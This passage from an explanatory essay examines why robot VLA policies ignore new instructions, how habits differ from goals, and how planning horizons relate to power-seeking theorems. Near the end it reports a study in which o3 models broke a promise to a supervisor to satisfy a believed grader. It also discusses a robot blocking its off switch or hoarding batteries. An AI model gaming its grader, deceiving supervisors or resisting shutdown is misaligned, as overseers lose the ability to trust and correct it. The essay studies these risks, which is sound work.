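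| Policy | Went for the requested item | Went for the usual item | Finished the task with the requested item | Finished it with the usual item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
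| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The robots mostly performed the wrong task very competently. Someone who watched GR00T N1.7 without knowing the instruction would have thought it was working almost perfectly.

π0.5 followed the new instruction most often, but even it did so in only about one simulated trial in eight. The new wording also made it clumsier. It finished about four in five of its attempts on the usual item, whereas with the normal instruction it succeeded 98.2% of the time. So the words did have some effect on π0.5, though they disturbed the old movement more often than they produced the new one.

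### What the words still do

The researchers also tried nonsensical instructions. When they replaced only the nouns, with requests like "pick up the volcano and place it in the trophy", π0.5 still put the usual item in the basket 96.6% of the time. When they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence about, say, a purple lamp next to a wolf, its success rate fell to 64.9%. In these scenes, the policy seems to depend somewhat on whether the sentence resembles a request, and hardly at all on which object the sentence names.

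The results were very different in LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks take place in the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. Random sentences reduced the four policies' success rates there from about 97% to between 4% and 12%. These were the same networks, fine-tuned on all of LIBERO, so they can evidently use an instruction to choose a task, and do so where the training data made it necessary.

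The researchers tested whether the swaps failed because the name of the requested object gets lost somewhere in the network. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. From the activations at the positions of the instruction's words, a probe could identify the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. These activations still encoded "milk" even though the arm usually went for the ketchup.

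This finding is less surprising than it sounds, because the probe reads the part of the network where the word "milk" came in. Its success shows only that the later layers have not erased the word. It does not show that the network linked "milk" to the carton on the table, or that the word helped determine the movement. The paper says its probes measure whether information is accessible, not whether the policy uses it. Testing whether the policy uses it requires changing the activations and seeing whether the arm does something else.

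The researchers also estimated how much of the information flowing into the movement computation came from the instruction. For π0.5, the share was 26% to 28% in LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and only 1.7% in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. This share is a poor measure of how much the instruction controls the robot. A road sign takes up very little of a driver's view but can still determine where the car goes. In RoboTwin 2.0, where the share was smallest, giving π0.5 a random sentence cut its success rate from 72.8% to 48.9%.

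The default seems to have grown much stronger during π0.5's fine-tuning, when each of these scenes came with a single task, though the evidence for this is correlational. Before fine-tuning, the model's activations for the instruction's words clustered by requested object. Afterwards, the clusters in the middle layers followed the scene instead. The researchers also broke the activations down into 12 components and found that all 12 had shifted from object towards scene in every layer they analysed from the second onwards.

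### Taking away the words, the object or the picture

Removing the instruction altogether measures the default more directly. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this on the ordinary LIBERO tasks in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They then built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that assigns new but feasible instructions to LIBERO scenes, and ran 50 trials on each of its 50 tasks. They counted how often the gripper touched the requested object and how often it touched the one from the original training task, though it could touch both in one trial. They tested π0.5, its predecessor π0, and OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of an open VLA with seven billion parameters.

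| Policy | LIBERO success with the instruction | LIBERO success without it | LIBERO-CF: touched the requested object | LIBERO-CF: touched the usual object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 30.8% | 65.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT could do more than two thirds of the benchmark without an instruction. When given a new instruction, it completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the old one in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. LIBERO-Goal was again the exception. Without an instruction, both policies succeeded there about 10% of the time, the score a policy would get by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time.

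Fang and colleagues then kept the new instructions but removed the usual object from the table. On average, the gripper touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, and the success rate doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from the presence of the usual object, not from an inability to understand the request or find the requested object. However, OpenVLA-OFT still touched the requested object in only 31.9% of trials, so the usual object was not its only problem.

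On a real robot, how strongly the policy defaulted to its usual task varied greatly from scene to scene. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. When they asked for the left or the right of three identical cups, the robot took the middle one, as in its training, in 15 of 20 trials. But when they asked for Sprite or Fanta instead of the usual Coke, it went for the wrong can only once in 20 trials. The model's earlier training on web data probably helped it with the names of well-known drinks. In another scene, the robot had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When told to put only the apple there, it often also added the banana.

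Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, reversed the experiment by holding the instruction fixed and changing the picture. They trained a small VLA on short movements in a given direction, such as lowering an object or moving it to the left. With the matching picture, the arm moved in the requested direction in 98% of 100 cases. This fell to 63% without a picture and to 66% with an unrelated picture of the same scene. With a picture from an episode in which the arm had moved the opposite way, it fell to 35%, worse than a coin toss. The camera image could therefore override even an instruction as simple as "up" in this policy.

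### The odds an instruction has to overcome

Fang and colleagues describe the competition between scene and instruction with Bayes' rule:

$$P(a \mid o, l) \;\propto\; P(a \mid o)\, P(l \mid a, o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ is what the robot observes and $l$ is the instruction. The factor $P(a \mid o)$ is how likely the action is given the scene alone. The factor $P(l \mid a, o)$ is how well the instruction fits that action in that scene. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the products add up to one only after rescaling.

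Say the scene alone makes going for the ketchup 95% likely and going for the milk 5% likely. When someone asks for the milk, the odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{milk} \mid o, l)}{P(\text{ketchup} \mid o, l)} = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{P(l \mid \text{milk}, o)}{P(l \mid \text{ketchup}, o)}$$

The first fraction is 1 to 19, so the instruction has to favour the milk by more than 19 to 1 to make it the likelier choice. Even if the instruction favours the milk by 10 to 1, the robot goes for it only about one time in three. At 100 to 1, it goes for the milk 84% of the time. To make the milk as likely as the ketchup was at the start, the instruction has to favour it by 361 to 1.

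For a person who understands English, the word "milk" easily provides such odds. A fine-tuned policy may never have seen the word make a difference in this scene, so it had little chance to learn them. π0.5 went for the requested item in 13.0% of trials and the usual one in 86.5%, or about 1 to 6.7. If the scene alone had given odds of 1 to 19, the instruction would have favoured the requested item by only about 3 to 1.

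The 95% is an invented figure, and these networks don't necessarily carry out this multiplication. But the formula shows that a policy can respond to an instruction and still fail to follow it nearly every time. It also shows two ways to make the policy follow instructions more often. Engineers can give the instruction more weight when the robot runs, or they can train the policy on data in which the robot's action is harder to predict from the scene and easier to predict from the instruction.

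### Giving the instruction more weight

Fang and colleagues tried the former with a method they call counterfactual action guidance. At each step they compute two action chunks, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

The chunk $a_{\text{cond}}$ depends on the instruction, $a_{\text{uncond}}$ depends only on the images and joint positions, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the guidance. With $\omega = 1$ the robot behaves as usual.

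Suppose the ketchup is 10 centimetres to the left of the hand and the milk is 10 centimetres to the right. Without an instruction, the policy moves the hand 10 centimetres left. When asked for the milk, it moves the hand only 4 centimetres left, so the instruction shifts the movement 6 centimetres to the right. With $\omega = 1.5$, the shift becomes 9 centimetres and the hand stops 1 centimetre left of where it started. With $\omega = 3$, the shift is 18 centimetres and the hand ends 8 centimetres to the right, close to the milk. With $\omega = 4$, the hand overshoots the milk. Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made the robots worse at handling objects, and they settled on 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

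In terms of Bayes' rule, guidance roughly raises the instruction's factor to the power $\omega$. Odds of 10 to 1 become about 32 to 1 at $\omega = 1.5$, enough to beat a scene that favours the ketchup by 19 to 1. (The correspondence is loose, because the method stretches movements and not probabilities.)

The version that worked best uses a second network, trained without any instructions, to compute $a_{\text{uncond}}$. With it, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of LIBERO-CF trials instead of 30.8%, and its success rate rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. It completed the old task in 36.2% of trials, down from 60.9%. On the real robot, the success rate rose by 17.2 percentage points on average. OpenVLA-OFT gained much less and reached the requested object in only 11.3% of trials, probably because the instruction had little effect on its movements for the method to amplify.

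### Training data in which the words matter

The alternative is to change the training data. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *CAST* why ordinary demonstrations teach policies to ignore language. If a picture of a chest of drawers nearly always comes with the task of opening a drawer, a network can predict the demonstrated movement from the picture alone. Using the words would not improve its predictions, so training doesn't encourage it.

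They express this as the mutual information between action and instruction given the observation, $I(a; \ell \mid o)$, which measures how much the words add to what the picture already reveals about the movement. It has a lower bound:

$$I(a; \ell \mid o) \;\geq\; H(\ell^a \mid o) - H(\ell^a \mid \ell, o)$$

Here $\ell$ is the full instruction, $\ell^a$ is a simple command describing the movement, such as "turn left", and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. If a scene always comes with the same command, both terms on the right are zero and the bound guarantees nothing. If four commands are equally common in a scene and the instruction always determines which one applies, the right-hand side is 2 bits, and a network that ignores the instruction will make many wrong predictions.

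CAST creates such variety from existing recordings. For a moment in a recorded episode, a vision-language model generates a description of something else the robot could have done there, together with a matching simple command. A second policy, which only needs to follow simple commands, generates the movement. A recording in which the robot turned right into a hallway can gain an alternative ending in which it turns left towards a door, with a new instruction to match. The training data then pairs the same picture with different instructions and movements.

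In navigation tests with 27 instructions in three real environments, a VLA trained on this data did 27% better than the same VLA without it. For a robot arm, the method doubled the success rate when other objects on the table made several tasks possible. Without those objects, the two versions did about equally well, which suggests that the extra data improved the policy's use of language and not its ability to grasp things. Human judges found only about 70% of the invented labels correct, so the method evidently works despite a fair amount of error in the labels.

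Lin and colleagues went further and left images out of part of the training. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short episodes, described each movement in words, and trained a policy to predict the movement from the description and the robot's joint positions. After fine-tuning, they tested it on a real robot that had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or set a drink down in one of nine squares. Within each task, the starting scene looked the same for every target, so only the instruction identified the target.

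Without the extra training, the policy succeeded in 38.3% of trials. Training on the same short episodes with the pictures left in raised this to 48.3%, and training on a mixture of episodes with and without pictures raised it to 83.3%. Some of this gain may come from better control of the arm, since a robot can pick the right shelf and still drop the book. But the large difference in success between the two kinds of training suggests that always having pictures had kept the policy from learning how the words related to its movements.

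Sometimes a policy's default behavior is not deeply entrenched, and one or two demonstrations are enough to change it. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with no demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket, it failed at the task in all ten trials. With one demonstration it succeeded twice, and with two it succeeded eight times. Other tasks improved less, and the number of trials is small.

### A policy with broader training

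π0.7 followed instructions substantially more often than π0.5 or its successor π0.6 when Ai and colleagues tested it, without fine-tuning, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The test used 14 scenarios with three to six instructions each. π0.7 was also better with unusual descriptions, such as a request for the object one would use to eat soup. Ai and colleagues had trained it on more varied data and prompts than its predecessors, and had randomly left out parts of the prompt during training so that it would learn to work with any combination of parts.

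In two of the tests, Ai and colleagues asked the robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed. When clearing tables, the robots had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the test instruction was to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. The other test was to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though the company had collected data only for moving it from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than the older models on both.

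For the microwave task, however, the generated images in the prompt were critical. The image generator, which had learned from web images and videos, turned the words into a picture, and the policy acted on that picture. In Bayesian terms, the picture was stronger evidence for the unusual task than the words alone. Part of the robot's ability to follow this instruction therefore came from the image generator, not the policy.

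These tests do not show that π0.7 would pass the swaps that π0.5 failed. Unlike π0.7, the versions of π0.5 in those experiments had just been fine-tuned on a few tasks per scene, often only one, which produces strong defaults. Still, variety in the data probably helps. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of the robot data with the greatest variety of tasks, π0.7 became considerably worse at short tasks it had never seen, more so than when they removed a random 20%. They did not repeat this comparison for instructions that contradict the data.

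The benchmarks are therefore better evidence about narrowly adapted robots than about broadly trained ones. Fang and colleagues defend their design by arguing that customers will also fine-tune a general model on a few tasks and expect it to handle others. This seems right, so the results are a serious warning for a factory that adapts a VLA to one workstation. But a default behavior created with 20 demonstrations is weak evidence that large-scale training gives policies lasting objectives.

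### A rival goal, a habit or an artefact of the data

One could describe the scene-driven default as the policy's own goal. The policy skillfully reaches for the ketchup whatever the instruction. On the real robot, Fang and colleagues shifted the objects between trials, so π0.5 could not have reached the wrong cup just by replaying one recorded movement. An observer would predict the arm's path well by assuming that the robot is trying to reach the usual object, which is Dennett's standard for attributing a goal.

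But it is hard to say what this goal would be. Tomato sauce is in six of the ten LIBERO scenes from the swap experiments and is the usual item in only one. A policy with a lasting goal of putting tomato sauce in baskets should go for it in all six. The three policies that most often ignored the new instruction went for each scene's usual item in more than 96% of trials, so they rarely went for tomato sauce in the other five. The only goal that fits is something like "do what the demonstrations did in this scene", which is little more than a description of imitation training.

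A habit triggered by sight explains the results more simply. Someone who means to visit a friend on Saturday may turn towards the office at the usual junction, while still steering skilfully around a cyclist. The policy's movements can likewise be flexible even if its response depends on a particular scene. This would explain why the robot added the banana after the apple, why performance improved when Fang and colleagues removed the usual object, and why the same network ignores the instruction in one scene and depends on it in another.

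The removal experiment is not conclusive, because a system with a rival goal might also turn to the instruction once its preferred object was gone. Hiding the ketchup under a bowl would be a better test. A policy that had the goal of getting the ketchup, and some memory of where it was, would have a reason to lift the bowl, whereas a habit triggered by seeing the bottle would stop once the bottle was hidden. The difference matters for the power-seeking argument, because a habit of this kind gives a robot no reason to keep the ketchup available or to stop anyone from taking it away.

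The default exists because the demonstrations paired each scene with so few tasks, and in that sense it is an artefact of the data. But as with the collie's urge to herd, its origin does not settle what it is. To find out, one has to examine what the default responds to now.

### The outcome-devaluation test

Animal psychologists have a standard way to distinguish habits from goal-directed action. In an experiment published by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in 1981, hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free ones. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

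The rats that had come to dislike the pellets they worked for pressed the lever less. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined their knowledge that the lever produced those pellets with their new dislike of them. Adams reported a year later that rats with much longer training kept pressing at the usual rate. Their pressing had become a habit that the lever triggered regardless of the food's current value.

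Applying this to a robot requires a way to make an outcome less valuable without retraining the movement that leads to it. Engineers could do this by further training the vision-language model inside a VLA on pictures and text alone, with no arm movements. They could teach it that ketchup in the basket is a bad result, then check that it rates pictures of that result as bad. They would do the same for a different item in a second copy of the policy, then put both copies in the ketchup scene with an empty instruction and compare them. The extra training is needed because a robot can't get food poisoning, and an instruction such as "don't put the ketchup in the basket" wouldn't work when the policy's failure to follow instructions is what needs explaining.

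If the default is a goal, the copy that learned to rate ketchup in the basket as bad should go for the bottle less often than the other copy. If it is a habit, the two should do so about equally often. For a policy that learned only by imitation, the second result is much more likely. Its training strengthened the connection between a scene and a movement, and nothing in the objective required it to consult any judgement of how things would turn out. (Training by reward would not guarantee a different result, since a system can store how well an action paid without storing what it led to.)

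Lessons about ketchup could damage the policy's ability to recognise the bottle, and it would then avoid the ketchup for reasons unrelated to goals. To rule this out, the engineers could check that both copies still pick up the ketchup equally well when the task is to put it on a plate. Evidence of habit would also apply only to the default they tested. Rats can press one lever out of habit and another to get the food, and a network with billions of parameters could also contain both kinds of control.

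## How far ahead the policy looks and what its training rewards

Even a robot that passed the outcome-devaluation test might have no reason to seek power. A rat that presses a lever for a pellet is pursuing a goal, but the pellet is only seconds away. Gathering resources or avoiding shutdown is useful only to a system whose choices depend on more distant results. The policy's horizon therefore matters, meaning how far in the future a consequence can be and still influence its choice of action.

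### Chunk length, task length and training credit

π0.7 outputs one second of movement at a time, so it is tempting to conclude that its horizon is one second. But the length of a chunk does not show how far ahead the policy looks. A chess player announces one move at a time and may have thought ten moves ahead, whereas a pianist can play a long passage from memory without thinking ahead at all.

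How far ahead a policy looks is better judged by how late a result can come and still affect, during training, whether the policy repeats the movement that led to it. The time a robot spends on one instruction doesn't show this, because a robot can wipe a counter for five minutes by moving the cloth, at each moment, to whatever looks dirty.

Two recent systems show how much these lengths can differ. *Continue or Replan?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies LingBot-VLA, a four-billion-parameter VLA, on the simulated two-armed tasks of RoboTwin 2.0. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.6 that learned partly from reward. Both policies control their robots at 50 steps per second.

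| Length of time | Policy | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action chunk | π0.7, LingBot-VLA | 50 | 1 |
| Part of the chunk executed before the next one | π0.7 | 15 or 25 | 0.3 or 0.5 |
| Part of the chunk executed before the next one | LingBot-VLA | 50 | 1 |
| Movement in an average simulated task | LingBot-VLA | 269 | 5.4 |
| Time limit for folding a T-shirt or making an espresso | π∗0.6 | 10,000 | 200 |
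| Time limit for assembling a cardboard box | π∗0.6 | 30,000 | 600 |
| Span of training credit, imitation only | LingBot-VLA | none | none |
| Span of training credit, with reward | π∗0.6 | whole episode | minutes |

Imitation has no span of credit because its objective does not depend on what a movement leads to. π0.7 is somewhere in between because the quality labels in its prompts apply to whole episodes.

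### How short chunks can still correct errors

Suppose someone slides a cup ten centimetres to the left just after the robot's cameras have taken the images for the current chunk. For about half a second, the arm keeps moving towards where the cup was. Then the network receives new images and computes a chunk that moves the arm from its current position to the cup's new one. The policy doesn't need to detect that the cup moved. The same process corrects the robot's own small errors, since each chunk starts from where the arm actually ended up after the last one.

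A robot can therefore keep pursuing a cup without looking far ahead. Each time the network computes a chunk of actions, the instruction is still in the prompt and the cup is still in the camera image, which is enough to produce the next half second of reaching.

Engineers can make the robot more responsive by executing less of each chunk, but *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out that this takes more computing and creates more joins between separately generated chunks. If one chunk goes around a bottle on the left and the next goes around it on the right, the arm may hesitate in the middle. LingBot-VLA needs about 0.94 seconds to compute each chunk on the hardware Xu and colleagues used, so they estimate that a task with 5.4 seconds of movement takes 10.4 seconds in total.

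### A policy that decides when to re-plan

LingBot-VLA normally executes all 50 steps of a chunk before it uses new images. Xu and colleagues kept this schedule but shifted it by cutting the first chunk short at different points. In a task that involved putting two shoes in a box, the success rate ranged from 80% to 92% depending only on the shift. In one failed attempt, the robot closed its gripper by an amount the network had computed too early.

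Across 50 tasks, the average success rate was 93.7% with the best shift for each task and 82.5% with the worst. Some of that gap must be luck, because picking the best and worst of 50 results after the fact also selects for good and bad luck. But the explanation is plausible, because a robot can cross an empty table using old observations but needs a recent one to grasp an object.

Their remedy, the Bernoulli-Continuation Policy or BCP, is a network of about 16 million parameters attached to the VLA, whose own weights stay frozen. BCP can stop a chunk after 15 steps, 20 steps and so on up to 50. At each of these points except the last, it outputs a probability $p_i$ of continuing. The probability of stopping at the $k$-th point is

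$$P(E = e_k) = p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_{k-1}\,(1 - p_k)$$

where $E$ is the number of steps executed and $e_k$ the number at that point. If every $p_i$ is 0.9, the robot stops after 15 steps 10% of the time, stops after 20 steps 9% of the time, and executes the whole chunk 48% of the time.

Nobody can label the right moment to re-plan, because it depends on what happens afterwards. Xu and colleagues therefore trained BCP by reinforcement learning on the outcome of whole attempts. The reward is 0 for a failed attempt. For a successful one, it is 1 if the robot called the VLA as often as it would have on the fixed schedule, 1.42 if it made half as many calls, and 0.82 if it made twice as many.

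With BCP, LingBot-VLA's average success rate rose from 89.9% to 93.9% in simulation. On a real robot, it rose from 74% to 92% for grasping a slippery bottle and from 44% to 84% for hanging a mug on a rack. Re-planning every 20 steps on a fixed schedule did no better than executing full chunks, so the gain came from better timing, not simply from re-planning more often.

BCP gives the robot slightly more executive autonomy, because the system now chooses when to look as well as how to move. On Butlin's view, learning from reward over whole episodes matters for agency. By that standard, the small network that decides when to look is a better candidate for agency than the network 250 times its size that moves the arm. Neither network is rewarded for anything that happens after the attempt ends.

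### The case for bounded tasks

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be a single agent with lasting goals. It can consist of many services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A service can be extremely good at designing bridges without its bridge designs depending on what happens to the service next month. Drexler argues that the usual reasons for seeking power apply to open-ended goals in the world and are much weaker for bounded tasks.

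An example shows why. Someone tells a robot to put the dishes away, and it could first fetch a spare battery. The detour lowers its expected success with the dishes by 0.3, because it may run out of time. The battery then raises its expected success by 0.15 in each of $N$ later tasks. The total effect of the detour is

$$-0.3 + 0.15\,N$$

which is positive only if $N$ exceeds 2. With ten later tasks, the detour is worth 1.2 additional successes. But if training scores the policy on the current instruction alone, $N$ is 0 and the detour is simply a loss. The same reasoning applies if the detour consists of blocking access to the off switch so that the robot can keep working tomorrow.

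The argument is sound for what it covers, but a short horizon does not remove every incentive to avoid shutdown or acquire resources. A robot switched off halfway through washing the dishes does worse at that task. A robot with ten minutes to assemble a box could gain something from preventing interruptions in that time, or from taking a tool that someone else was using. A short horizon limits how much a robot can gain from preparation, and most large-scale ways of gaining power take much longer than ten minutes.

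### Discounting in the power-seeking theorems

Reinforcement learning often represents the horizon with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. At 50 steps per second, a discount factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a reward every 1.4 seconds, so a reward three minutes away has practically no influence.

Discounting also changes the battery example. If each later task counts for a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, the benefit becomes

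$$0.15\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \cdots + \delta^N)$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the sum in brackets stays below 1 however many tasks remain, so the detour is never worth taking. It can be worth taking only if $\delta$ is above two thirds.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the link between horizons and power precise. They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there on average over many possible reward functions:

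$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[ V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s) \right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $R$ is a reward function, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted reward an agent can expect from $s$ onwards, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing just because the future is long. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end such as being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A situation where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other situation has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

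The theorems show when most reward functions favour actions that lead to more power. "Most" has a specific meaning: among all the ways of shuffling which situations get which rewards, at least as many favour the action with more options as disfavour it. How much this depends on the discount factor varies from theorem to theorem:

- At $\gamma = 0$, an optimal policy simply takes the action with the best immediate reward. If rewards are independent and follow the same distribution everywhere, an action gains nothing by leading to more options later. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a lemma that optimal policies are also greedy in this way when $\gamma$ is close to 0.
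- For values strictly between 0 and 1, optimal policies tend to keep options open, provided that the futures after one action contain a copy of the futures after the other, plus something extra. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that environments rarely meet this condition exactly.
- The theorem that applies to many ordinary environments concerns average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. It is the basis for their conclusion that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down.

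So the mathematics broadly supports the case for short horizons, though it gives no safe upper limit for $\gamma$. It also applies only to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. No robot policy is optimal, and Turner and colleagues expect, but do not show, that their results extend to trained policies. The theorems apply even less to a policy that learned only by imitation, since its training did not maximise reward.

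### What imitation copies from people who plan

This last fact weakens the reassurance too. Setting $N = 0$ in the battery example assumes that training scored the policy on success at the current task. Imitation does not score success at any task, so neither the loss of 0.3 nor the gain of 0.15 affects what the policy learns. It learns from how often the people in the recordings took the detour. If they fetched a spare battery in 40% of similar situations, a good copy will do so about 40% of the time, whatever $N$ is. If they never did, the copy probably won't either, even when the gain from the detour would be a hundred times the loss.

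A person steering a robot through a kitchen acts with later outcomes in mind, closing the fridge so that the milk will still be good tomorrow and putting the knives out of a child's reach. A policy that copies these movements serves the same ends, though it need not represent tomorrow or children. Similarly, a hiker who follows painted marks can reach a mountain hut without knowing it exists, because whoever painted the marks knew the way.

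How far ahead the policy looks can therefore be very different from how far ahead its behaviour has effects. One could test for this difference by unplugging the fridge to defrost it and propping its door open. A person who closes fridges to keep food cold would leave this one open, while a policy that had only copied the movement would probably close it.

Safety depends largely on what the recordings contain. People operating robots in household tasks presumably rarely make them hoard batteries or guard the off switch, so a policy would have few examples to copy. If they did, the policy could learn to do the same even if training assigned credit over only a short span. But the copied behaviour would probably be brittle, because the policy would have no reason to look for another method when the usual one failed, as a system that pursued power as a means would.

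### What reinforcement learning changed in π∗0.6

With reward, training can make a movement more likely because of what it led to. For π∗0.6, Amin and colleagues let a robot attempt a task many times, sometimes with a person taking over to correct it, and people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward at each step was

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

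where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. There is no discount, so a second wasted at the start costs as much as a second wasted at the end.

A separate network, the value function $V$, learned to estimate the total reward still to come from the camera images and the instruction. For attempts that succeed, this is minus the number of steps remaining. The engineers could then calculate the advantage of a movement, or how much better things went than the value function had predicted:

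$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+n-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+n}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt needs another 3,000 steps, or one minute. The robot smooths out a sleeve for 50 steps, and the prediction drops to 2,900. The advantage is $-50 - 2{,}900 + 3{,}000 = 50$, so the movement saved 50 steps, or one second. If the sleeve slips instead and the prediction rises to 3,400, the advantage is $-450$, a loss of nine seconds. Smoothing the sleeve gets credit for the quicker folding that follows, just as moving the bottle got credit for the cup.

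This credit reaches the policy indirectly, through text labels. Movements with an advantage above a threshold are labeled "Advantage: positive", and the others "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate all of them with the label in its prompt. When the robot works, the engineers put the positive label in the prompt, much as they always ask π0.7 for a five. They also labeled every human correction positive, so this method doesn't teach the policy to treat a person taking over as a setback.

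On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, training on data from the robot's own attempts more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In a separate test, the robot had to fold one T-shirt to a strict standard that included leaving the collar facing up. Two rounds of 600 attempts produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time. This would have been difficult with imitation alone, because a policy trained that way copies mistakes unless someone filters them out.

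π∗0.6 also made espresso for 13 hours straight, but that does not give it a 13-hour horizon. In training, each attempt was a separate episode, and credit stopped at its end. If the robot saved ten seconds by leaving a tool in an awkward place, its reward went up even if the next cup then took 30 seconds longer. With $N = 0$, it had no more incentive to tidy up for the next task than to gather resources for it.

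The company could change this without changing the network by rewarding the number of espressos made in an eight-hour shift. At 200 seconds each, that is 144 cups. For the first cup, $N$ would be 143, and a detour like the one for the battery would be worth about 21 additional cups. The chunks would be as short as before, and the instruction would still be to make an espresso.

The value function in π∗0.6 predicts how long a task will take, but it is a training tool that the robot does not need to work, so its predictions don't show that the policy itself looks ahead. The policy tends to make movements that went well, and it might also look ahead to some extent. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, found that simulated foragers trained by reward developed implicit planning without a built-in planner. Those agents had to explore, remember where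 food was and stay alive, which requires far more foresight than folding a shirt.

### When reward teaches a different goal

A policy can learn to pursue something other than what its training rewards. In a classic example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021), agents were trained in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points (10), but during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed the coin.

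Both "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned full reward in training, so the reward could not distinguish them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with more varied training and found that placing coins at random within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Predicting such outcomes is still difficult. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) wrote that the field had no principled account of how agents would generalise, so they examined more than 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

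A robot could easily make the same mistake. Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if it ended up on the stack in the top right corner of the table. A policy could learn to put shirts on the stack or to put them in that corner, and nobody would know which until someone moved the stack. Either behavior could be a habit rather than a goal, as with the scene-driven defaults of imitation-trained policies. But reward strengthens whatever works, so a policy trained with it can become very good at reaching the wrong target.

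### Language models that learn to please their grader

In CoinRun, the agents learned to follow a feature of the level, but a more capable system might learn to follow the reward process itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

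Their method resembles outcome devaluation, but it changes beliefs about the grader instead of the value of an outcome. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred completing tasks. Both copies then received a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

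The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers as training went on. The effect changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers instead, so reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

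Researchers are now trying to explain why such traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If the trait itself stays the same in each case and only its frequency changes, the equation reduces to

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

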